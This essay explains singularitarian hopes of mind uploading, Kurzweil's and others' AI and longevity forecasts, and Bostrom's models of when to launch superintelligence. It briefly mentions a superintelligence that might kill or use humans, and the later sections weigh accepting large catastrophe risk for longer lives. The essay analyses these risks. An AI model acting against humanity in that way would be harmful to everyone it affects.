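# The hope of mind uploading within one's own lifetime and the debate over when advanced AI will arrive

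## What singularitarians believe and where uploading comes in

Singularitarians expect a technological singularity, roughly the point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and drives change too fast for people to foresee. They think it can turn out well and want to help bring it about. Many also hope, for themselves, that such AI will make mind uploading possible. Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer so that the person, supporters hope, lives on after the body fails. The date matters a great deal to people with this hope, because a middle-aged reader has a fair chance of living to 2045 but would not reach 2145 within an ordinary lifespan.

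People in this debate tend to conflate the arrival of human-level AI, superintelligence and mind uploading. Human-level AI, which many people call AGI, could do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly all such tasks. Uploading is a separate technology, and either kind of AI could exist for a long time without it. An AI timeline is a forecast of when one of these two levels of AI will arrive, and it doesn't give a date for uploading.

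### Good's argument and Vinge's date

The argument for runaway progress comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of the human species depends on building such a machine early. Good argued that a machine far surpassing the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any engineer could, and that machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

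The argument doesn't specify how much each improvement helps with the next. If every gain in ability makes possible a further gain at least as large, growth continues until it reaches physical limits. If each further gain is only half as large, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the total never passes 2. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which case holds. No such machine was built in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more likely than not that one would be.

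The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its usual name and a new date in a talk for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, because beyond that point human models of the future would stop working.

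Vinge based the date mainly on the steady growth of computing power. Because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he gave a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That window has four years left. He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, rather than the three that optimists estimated. In that case, hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would wake up.

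The extropians, a circle of technological optimists who gathered around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988, did the sum explicitly. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, reported 2035 as the most common guess and showed how to reach a date of that kind:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) each, and a peak firing rate of 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second.
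- A personal computer of 1998 managed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. The cost of hiring one engineer bought roughly a hundred of them, or 2 × 10¹² bits per second, which is 50,000 times too little.
- Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years. Sixteen doublings close the gap, and they take 32 years.

That gives 2030 as the date for affordable hardware. AI also needs software, which Vinge expected to take longer, with many false starts. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that worked on the risks of superintelligence, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem in need of new insight, and said it did not know exactly when the intelligence explosion would come.

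Some AI leaders now use the word even more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Nobody can upload a mind in 2026, so in this sense the singularity can arrive without bringing uploading any nearer.

### From believer to activist

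Mark Potts, an extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991. According to the *Lexicon of Terms*, a glossary of transhumanist vocabulary, he meant only a person who believes the concept of a singularity. (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who wanted to start a movement, gave the word its stronger sense. By his account, preserved on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he asked Potts for ownership of the word, got it, and defined it to involve activism.

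In *The Singularitarian Principles*, the founding text and a kind of annotated creed, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". He required the event to be natural, not mystical, and ruled out a private singularity. For example, a woman who expects the first upload to take control of everything, and who wants to be that upload, is not a singularitarian because she does not intend to share everyone else's fate. Selfish motives alone did not disqualify anyone. A person could join in order to live forever, as long as he believed that everyone else had the same prospect.

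In *The Plan to Singularity*, written before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date and rated 2005 as better. Because activists try to bring the event forward, a target year is partly a forecast and partly a deadline they set themselves, and readers cannot easily tell how much it reflects each.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, brought the word "singularitarian" to a much larger public in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that the book includes a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Kurzweil defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, so the definition includes a personal stake but requires no activism. Other writers, LessWrong adds, apply the term to anyone who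 predicts a singularity. Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) observed that few people have ever wanted the label, so a count of self-described singularitarians would miss most people who share the hope.

### How uploading would work

The form of uploading that researchers discuss most would need whole brain emulation, a working computer model built from a detailed scan of one particular brain. The procedure has three stages.

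First, technicians preserve the brain, by freezing it or fixing it with chemicals, and scan it. With present methods, they image the surface of the tissue under an electron microscope, shave off an extremely thin layer, and repeat until they reach the far side. The scan destroys the brain. Second, software reconstructs the brain from the images by tracing each neuron, finding its synapses, and estimating how strongly each synapse acts on the next cell. By one estimate, the finished map would take up somewhat less than 20,000 terabytes. Third, a computer runs the model, calculating from moment to moment which neurons fire, while a simulated or robotic body provides sensory input and carries out movements.

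All of this assumes that the scan captures everything that makes up a particular person's mind. Hibbert and colleagues assumed that memory, belief, desire and identity lie in the pattern of synapses. If they lie partly in molecules that an electron microscope does not show, a model built from a perfect wiring diagram might not behave like the person.

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University described a gradual alternative in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon measures a thin layer of cells at the surface of the brain and writes a program that imitates them. The patient presses a button that switches the simulation in and the real cells out, and compares the two. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the dead layer and starts on the one below. At the end the skull is empty and the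 patient, if Moravec is right, has been thinking without a break. Hibbert and colleagues describe a finer-grained version in which tiny computers gradually replace the neurons inside the living brain. Extropians at first used the word "uploading" only for this process, and preferred it to the older "downloading" because they assumed the new hardware would have more capacity than the old.

Philosophers have not settled whether an upload would be the same person as the patient. According to what the *Lexicon of Terms* calls continuity identity theory, a person is the same person as the past and future selves with whom they are physically and temporally continuous. A destructive scan breaks that continuity, so on this view the patient dies and a copy with the patient's memories wakes up. According to the rival view, pattern identity theory, whoever carries forward the pattern of the patient's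 mind is the patient. Replacing brain cells gradually should satisfy continuity theorists better than a scan, because it leaves no gap and makes no duplicate. But it also ends with a machine and no brain, and some philosophers doubt that the speed of the change can determine whether the patient survives. No experiment could obviously settle the question, because the upload would remember being the patient either way.

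### Why a date for AI becomes a date for one's own death

Singularitarians argue that human engineers may need a century or more to build the scanners and work out the neuroscience that uploading requires, but that a superintelligence would do the same work far faster. Anyone alive when superintelligence arrives would then have to survive only a little longer to be uploaded, and so could avoid dying of old age.

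It helps to write the condition out. Let *H* be the year of human-level AI, *a* the number of years from there to superintelligence, *b* the number of years from superintelligence to a working upload, and *D* the year in which a given person would otherwise die. The person lives to see uploading if

*H* + *a* + *b* < *D*.

If *a* and *b* together come to five years, human-level AI in 2040 would save someone who would otherwise die in 2065, but human-level AI in 2070 would not. When the two lags are short, then, moving an AI forecast by thirty years can determine whether the forecaster expects to be saved. Critics find this suspicious, and in 2007 Kevin Kelly expressed the suspicion as the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that favourable predictions mostly fall within the predictor's lifetime.

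If *b* is forty years, human-level AI in 2030 is too late for the same person. The hope depends on *b* as much as on *H*, but an AI timeline gives only *H*. The case for a small *b* rests on analogy. Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads, and that superhuman minds would bring a similar speedup. Developments that people had expected to take a million years might come within a century. This is a better reason to expect faster research in general than to expect fast uploading, which requires building machines and testing them on living tissue, and biological processes limit how fast those tests can go. Hibbert and colleagues said non-destructive uploading would have to wait for nanotechnology, the manufacture of machines atom by atom, which does not yet exist in the form they had in mind.

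People who live to see superintelligence also need it, or whoever controls it, to leave them alive and offer them the procedure. Vinge thought immortality would be achievable only in the best case he could imagine, and he listed human extinction among the other possibilities. Even in the best case, he doubted that a mind that kept growing for thousands of years would still feel much sympathy for the person it started as. Yudkowsky granted in 2000 that a superintelligence with no reason to be fond of humanity might use people for their atoms.

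Yudkowsky nevertheless drew the personal conclusion more openly than almost anyone. He wrote that putting the singularity off to a later generation would condemn many people then living to certain death by old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He later turned against haste. Some people try to escape the inequality through cryonics, the storage of a body or brain at very low temperature after death. For a person whose brain is preserved well enough, *D* is no longer a deadline. Hibbert and colleagues reported that many extropians had arranged for cryonic storage, and admitted that repair was "far from a certainty".

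### When emulation comes first

Uploading could also come first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a world in which engineers learn to scan and run human brains before anyone has built superintelligence by other means. Emulated people could then lead to advanced AI. Biological neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while electronic circuits switch billions of times, so an emulated engineer on good enough hardware might do years of work in days. A company could also run thousands of copies of its best engineer.

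In that order, *H* drops out of the inequality. The date of uploading depends on progress in microscopy and neuroscience and on the price of computing, and a person who wanted to live to see it would do better to fund brain scanning than to hope for a breakthrough in AI. So far, events have not followed this order. Developers built the AI systems of 2026 by training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, without emulating a brain. Researchers have simulated the nervous systems of worms, flies and mice only to varying degrees, and have not emulated a human brain. People who hope to be uploaded therefore mostly have to hope that AI will develop the technology.

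Many people who expect advanced AI soon take no interest in uploading, and their forecasts do not depend on it. A short timeline on its own is therefore little evidence that its author hopes to live forever. Good never mentions uploading in his argument. Yudkowsky counted among the singularitarians people who expected no more than an enormous economic acceleration that would end poverty and hunger. He thought they should spend their efforts in much the same way as those who expected everyone to move into a computer. Others expect superintelligence soon and fear that it will kill them.

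## The case that it will come in time for people now alive

Ray Kurzweil has made the most detailed case that people now alive can live long enough to upload their minds. He expects human-level AI in 2029, uploading by the end of the 2030s, and the singularity in 2045. By "singularity" he means a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", not the first superhuman machine. In the inequality *H* + *a* + *b* < *D*, he allows about ten years for the two lags together and expects medicine to push back *D* in the meantime.

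### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology advances exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He thought the overall rate of progress was doubling every ten years. If that continued, the twenty-first century would bring about 15,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in the year 2000. Kurzweil expected the doublings themselves to speed up, and his estimate was 20,000 years.

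He wrote the argument out for computing as a small model, in which *V* is the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V* because engineers design computers with computers. These assumptions give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which is exponential growth. He then let spending on computing grow exponentially, so that d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*ct*)*W*. The logarithm of *W* then grows exponentially, and each doubling of *W* takes less time than the one before.

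Kurzweil checked this against 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five different technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but engineers then move to another. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

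The model depends heavily on its first assumption, that each addition to knowledge adds as much speed as the last. Suppose instead that good ideas get harder to find, so that *V* grows only with the square root of *W*. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *k*√*W*, and computing power then grows linearly. Its growth would stay exponential only if spending kept rising. It is hard to tell from the twentieth-century data which case is right, because spending rose throughout.

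Kurzweil's favourite precedent is the Human Genome Project. Critics pointed out at the start that it would take thousands of years at the scanning speeds of the day, but biologists finished the fifteen-year project slightly early. Believers think brain mapping looks hopeless now because people are again judging by current scanning speeds.

### How he reaches his dates

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He added that an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold underestimate would delay the date by ten years, which is a short time in the history of technology but about the remaining life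 expectancy of a 78-year-old man.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) acknowledged that hardware alone does not think, and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He claimed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

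He reached 2045 by a different calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. By the mid-2040s it buys 10²⁶.
- The world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
- The machines built in one year of the early 2030s can therefore do 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly as many as all human brains together. Those built in one year of the mid-2040s can do 10³⁵, a billion times as many.

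Kurzweil judged that computing power equal to that of all human brains would not yet transform human life enough to count as a singularity, but that a billion times as much would. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, saw no reason why the lower threshold would not be disruptive enough, and thought the higher one made more sense as an upper bound. It also pointed out that he never measures the growth of software in years, so his argument does not establish that software would be ready when the hardware was. His date of 2045 is therefore much less exact than it looks, and could be too early or too late.

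Uploading needs more computing than human-level AI because the machine has to reproduce a particular person's brain, not just its abilities. Kurzweil estimated that it would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 10¹⁸ bits of memory, and expected $1,000 to buy both in the early 2030s. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would travel through the capillaries and scan the living brain from inside. He expected nanobots by the late 2020s and, allowing some years for refinement, uploading by the end of the 2030s. He also thought most people would upload gradually, by adding machine intelligence to their brains until the biological part hardly mattered.

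### Surviving until then

Kurzweil turned 78 in February 2026 and would be 97 in 2045. His goal is not to die at all, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). He expects to achieve this through longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey coined the term in 2004. When the host of Science Friday mentioned his idea that people might live forever, Kurzweil said this was not exactly his claim and began discussing escape velocity. He thinks accidents and infections would still kill people, according to Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026).

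In 2018 Kurzweil expected escape velocity in ten to twelve years. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reported the date in his latest book as 2030. By 2025, according to MIT News, he was saying "roughly 2032", and Business Today (2026) reported the same year. Over those eight years his predicted date moved two to four years later, so the expected wait still shortened by about four to six years.

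Kurzweil bases his forecast on AI, which, according to Gefen, he expects to screen millions of molecules and simulate their effects, whereas laboratories now test a few at a time. He also expects simulated trials to replace human trials. But Gefen reports that most work on reversing ageing is still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research, and much of it targets single diseases. Earlier forecasts in this field did not come true on time. In 2005 Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, and de Grey expected researchers to rejuvenate mice within ten years and to have human therapies five to ten years after that.

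To upload, a man who is 78 in 2026 would first have to live to 84 on roughly the medicine that exists now. By then, researchers must have found treatments that work in people of that age, and regulators must have approved them. The treatments have to protect his brain as well as his heart, because dementia would destroy what the scanner is meant to copy. If Kurzweil's other dates hold, he could upload at about 91, or at 97 if uploading comes only with the singularity.

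A rough calculation shows how much the medicine must do. Suppose the man's risk of dying is 5% a year at 78 and doubles every eight years, which is close to what American men face. His chance of living to 2045 is then:

- about 9% if medicine stands still;
- about 23% if escape velocity arrives in 2032 and medicine adds exactly one year per year from then on;
- about 48% if treatments from 2032 instead halve his risk of death every three years;
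- about 11% if escape velocity arrives in 2040 and medicine then adds one year per year.

Kurzweil has about a two-in-three chance of reaching 2032. His chance of reaching 2045 is low because escape velocity, at its minimum, only stops the yearly risk of death from rising. An 84-year-old whose risk stays at 8% a year has only a one-in-three chance of living another thirteen years. Someone of Kurzweil's age therefore needs medicine that makes him younger, and needs it almost on schedule. A person who is 40 now will be 59 in 2045 and will probably live that long without any new medicine.

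### How the predictions have fared

Kurzweil's forecast about AI has held up better than his forecasts about the brain. Since 2005 he has predicted human-level AI for 2029, and he has a bet on the Turing test that will be settled that year. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the date looks much less far-fetched than when he chose it.

In the same book, however, he predicted that within two decades neuroscientists would understand in detail how every region of the brain works, and they still do not. Scanning has not kept to his trend either. If resolution had doubled every year since 2005, a scanner that could make out details a millimetre wide then would now make out details of half a nanometre, less than the width of a DNA molecule. Even if half of the doublings had gone into speed, it would show details smaller than a cell, which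 is far beyond any hospital scanner.

Kurzweil expected engineers to build human-level AI by working out how the brain operates, which would also give them much of the science that uploading requires. Developers have taken a different approach. He may turn out to be right that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, but building it will not produce a theory of the brain.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions about ordinary technology also failed. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he expected computers to "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina.

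Hans Moravec, the roboticist who described the gradual transfer of a mind, based his forecasts on computing power too. In *Mind Children* he estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10¹³ operations per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that he later scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons, which raised the figure to 10¹⁴. The price of computing had fallen faster than he expected, so a $1,000 machine would still reach the higher figure by about 2030. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the computing power needed in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted household robots with the mental abilities of a lizard by 2010 and a robot with human intellect by 2040.

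A top consumer graphics card of 2023 cost about $1,600 and could do roughly 10¹⁵ simple, low-precision operations per second. That is more than Moravec thought a brain needs, but per dollar it is about a thirtieth of what Kurzweil forecast for that year. Nobody knows whose estimate of the brain's computing power is closer, so it is unclear whether cheap hardware can match it yet.

Others have predicted dates for uploading or for the medicine that leads up to it. Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near* describes a conference that the Russian multimillionaire Dmitry Itskov organised around the idea of uploading by 2045. The table lists these predictions alongside older ones by Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

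| Predictor and birth year | What the person predicted, and when | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1916 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not (1965) | By 2000 | Passed, wrong |
| Vinge, 1944 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years (1993) | 2023 | Passed, wrong |
| Vinge, 1944 | Surprise if it came later than this (1993) | 2030 | Not yet due |
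| Moravec, 1948 | A personal computer with the power of a human brain (1988) | 2028 | Met early, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1948 | Machines ahead of people in every important way (1988) | 2038 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1948 | Brain-matching hardware in cheap machines (1998) | 2020s | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1948 | Person-sized household robots with lizard-like abilities (1999) | 2010 | Passed, wrong |
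| Moravec, 1948 | A mobile robot with human intellect (1999) | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky, 1979 | The singularity, as a target for activists (about 2000) | 2005 to 2010 | Passed, missed |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | Computers "disappear" into glasses and contact lenses | 2009 | Passed, wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | A brain's worth of computing for $1,000 (2001) | About 2023 | Passed, short on his estimate of the brain |
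| Kurzweil, 1948 | A detailed understanding of every brain region (2005) | 2025 | Passed, wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | A computer passes the Turing test (2005) | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | Longevity escape velocity (2025) | About 2032 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | Successful uploading (2005) | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | The singularity (2005) | 2045 | Not yet due |
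| De Grey, 1963 | A 50% chance of longevity escape velocity (2021) | 2036 | Not yet due |
| Itskov, 1980 | Uploading, as the theme of his conference (2013) | 2045 | Not yet due |

None of the dates forecast in the table for escape velocity or uploading has arrived yet. Believers can therefore be judged directly only on their forecasts about computing and AI, which are indirect evidence of how well they predict the technologies that would keep them alive.

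### The argument from automated research

Believers can also argue for an early date without relying on trend lines. They can argue that the poor record of brain scanning so far is a bad guide to its future, because AI will finish the work that human scientists are doing slowly. Once AI can do research as well as people can, companies can run very many copies of it at high speed. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than people do, so that one calendar year would be like a millennium for them. Decades of neuroscience might then take a few years.

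AI has made the first step of this argument much easier to believe. By December 2026 it had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and computers had checked some of the proofs step by step. It is now hard to argue that AI could never have original ideas at the level of the best scientists.

These results are good evidence for a short *a*, the lag between human-level AI and superintelligence, because AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments that run on computers. They are much weaker evidence for a short *b*, the lag between superintelligence and uploading. Mathematicians need no specimens and can use a computer to check a finished proof, but neuroscientists have to prepare, cut and image tissue, then find out whether a model built from the images behaves like the animal. Suppose brain emulation needs forty more years of work at the present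 pace, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the work still takes just over twenty years. To finish in five years, AI would also have to speed up the experiments about fourfold.

Believers reasonably answer that a superintelligence could design better microscopes, run thousands of them at once, and choose experiments so well that it needed far fewer. It could also replace some experiments with simulations. Kurzweil's example is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On Science Friday, he contrasted the 170,000 proteins whose shapes people had worked out with the 200 million that AlphaFold 2 predicted in 2022. This thousandfold increase came in biology, a field that depends on experiments.

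But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. Nobody has a comparable collection of human brains, scanned down to the synapse and matched with records of how each person thought and behaved. AI can help a good deal with the second stage of emulation, in which software traces neurons through finished images. The mathematical results don't show how fast anyone can image a whole human brain, or whether the images would capture what makes up a person. Neuroscientists tend to give much later dates for emulation than Kurzweil does.

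The
best argument believers have is still that AI will automate the research needed for uploading. It does not depend on Kurzweil's failed scanning forecasts, and progress in 2026 supports its premise about AI. Its weak point is how fast experiments could run under superintelligence, since there is no evidence yet either way.

### How believers act on it

Kurzweil has organised much of his life around living to see the later stages of his timetable. His father died of heart disease at 58, when Kurzweil was 22, and he developed type 2 diabetes himself in his thirties. In 2005 he was taking 250 supplements a day and several intravenous treatments a week. *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a profile of him at 61, reports that he was taking 150 pills a day.

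Kurzweil has offered his own test results as evidence that the regime works. At 56, he reported that the clinic of Terry Grossman, the doctor who devised the programme with him, had measured his biological age as 40. He also wrote that he had reversed his diabetes and no longer showed any sign of it. *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates* quotes him more recently as saying that he has diabetes and wears an artificial pancreas, and that a new drug has brought his LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, down to 10. The artificial pancreas and the drug fit his general claim that medicine keeps producing new tools, but they do not show that the supplements slowed his ageing. Results from one man, with no comparison group, could not show that.

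Some believers also sign cryonics contracts, usually paying with a life insurance policy that names the cryonics organisation as the beneficiary. Kurzweil has an arrangement with Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, and treats it as a fallback. Someone who fully trusted cryonics would have little reason to take 150 pills a day to live longer. People who do both seem to think cryonics is unlikely to work but better than burial.

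This conduct follows from what believers think they could gain, though it looks extreme to people who expect an ordinary lifespan. Suppose a woman thinks living to 2045 would give her a 20% chance of another thousand years, the lifespan that Kurzweil says someone already born may reach. A precaution that raises her chance of living to 2045 by one percentage point then adds two years to her life expectancy (0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000). For someone who would have ten ordinary years left in 2045, the same precaution adds about five weeks. The believer therefore has good reason to put about twenty times as much effort into it.

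The calculation depends almost entirely on the 20% figure. At 0.2%, the thousand years would add only about a week to the precaution's value, and no one has data that could distinguish between the two figures. By the same arithmetic, getting superintelligence sooner is worth a great deal to anyone who might otherwise die before it arrives, and in 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom based a model of AI timing on this idea.

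## The case for hurrying, and why some who share the hope want delay

Someone who hopes to be uploaded has a selfish reason to want superintelligence soon. Whether society should hurry too depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that for utilitarians, who judge an action by how much well-being it produces, the answer depends on how they regard people who do not exist yet.

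On the impersonal view, possible future people matter as much as people alive now. To estimate how many there could be, Bostrom supposed that a civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If simulating one brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, that is enough for 10³⁸ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster would then mean losing about 10²⁹ potential lives, or more than ten trillion if only biological people count.

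Bostrom concluded that anyone who holds the impersonal view should put safety first and hardly care about speed, even though this argument sounds like a case for rushing. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes almost nothing compared with extinction, which would waste everything. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

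On the person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only through its effects on people who exist. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the far future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if some of them could, they have vastly more to lose, and they would lose it just as surely by dying of old age a year before the technology that could save them arrives. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying too soon.

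He thought it unwise to put the chance of surviving that long below about 1%, because technology forecasters have such a poor record that nobody should be nearly certain the breakthroughs will not come in time. A poor record is a reason for wide uncertainty, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, and the expected gain is a hundred times larger at 1%.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the person-affecting side in detail and leaves the impersonal side for later. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, a common comparison, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

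His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine cuts everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and keeps it there. At that risk people live for about 1/0.0007 years on average, which he rounds to 1,400. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching with a probability *x* of failure therefore raises life expectancy when

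(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

The general form of the threshold is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the formula gives 97% again. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence fails to cure ageing and raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold drops to 33%.

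Bostrom mentions uploading as a more radical possibility but does not rely on it, and including it would barely change his result. If uploads lived for a million years, the break-even risk would rise from 97% to 99.996%. The result depends much more on how likely a successful launch is to bring long life. Suppose a successful launch has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with their 40. The average is then 176 years, and the break-even risk is 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the break-even risk is 25%. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing can therefore accept Bostrom's algebra and still refuse a 30% risk.

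Bostrom also treats human-level AI and superintelligence as a single launch whose benefits begin immediately, so both lags in the inequality *H* + *a* + *b* < *D* are zero. This assumption matters little for the average person, since a ten-year wait for the medicine lowers the threshold only to about 96%. But someone with a 6% annual risk of death would have a nearly even chance of dying during the wait.

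### How long to wait

Safety researchers may be able to make a launch less dangerous if they have more time. Bostrom therefore lets the risk start at *p*₀ and fall by a fixed proportion *g* each year, while people go on dying at the rate *m*₀. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years. At that moment, the expected years of life that a little more safety work would gain equal those that people would lose by dying in the meantime. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, any wait shortens lives on average.

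The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50%. The last two columns add a discount rate of 3%, which means people value a year of life 3% less for each year they must wait for it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discounting | Risk at launch, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 23% |
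| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 7.8 years | 9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Without discounting, the optimal wait is longest when safety work progresses at a middling rate. If progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is fast, researchers finish soon and the wait is short. The hardest result to accept is in the top row, where the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, yet the calculation favours an immediate launch.

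Discounting changes that row more than any other because it reduces the value of the extra years. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years of present life, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The famous 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in 3000 as much as next year, which few people do.

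Bostrom then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good. A person who discounts the future becomes impatient for it to begin, and the 15.3-year wait in the table shrinks to 5.7 years. He also allows for diminishing returns, so that an extra decade means less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. With a value for this effect from health economics, the wait goes back up to about nine years. That value implies only mild caution. A woman with 40 years left would turn down a coin toss between death and 80 years, but she would accept one between death and 103 years.

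Bostrom's more elaborate models divide the wait into the periods before and after human-level AI exists. In the first, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. In the second, they can test the human-level system itself and use it to help them, so he assumes very fast safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. With such tests, developers do better to choose when to launch based on the results than to fix a date in advance.

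The advice to hurry in the early stage depends on that burst of progress, which is assumed rather than measured, and on developers being willing to stop when the time comes. Bostrom himself estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which leaves little time for one company to pause alone.

He grants that better medicine would change the answer. If people could be confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safe launch, and fewer people would die during the wait than die in ten years at today's rates. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. That omission matters because most of the case for haste depends on people having no other way to avoid dying at the usual age.

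### What the young and the old should want

An average of 40 years covers people with very different prospects. Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

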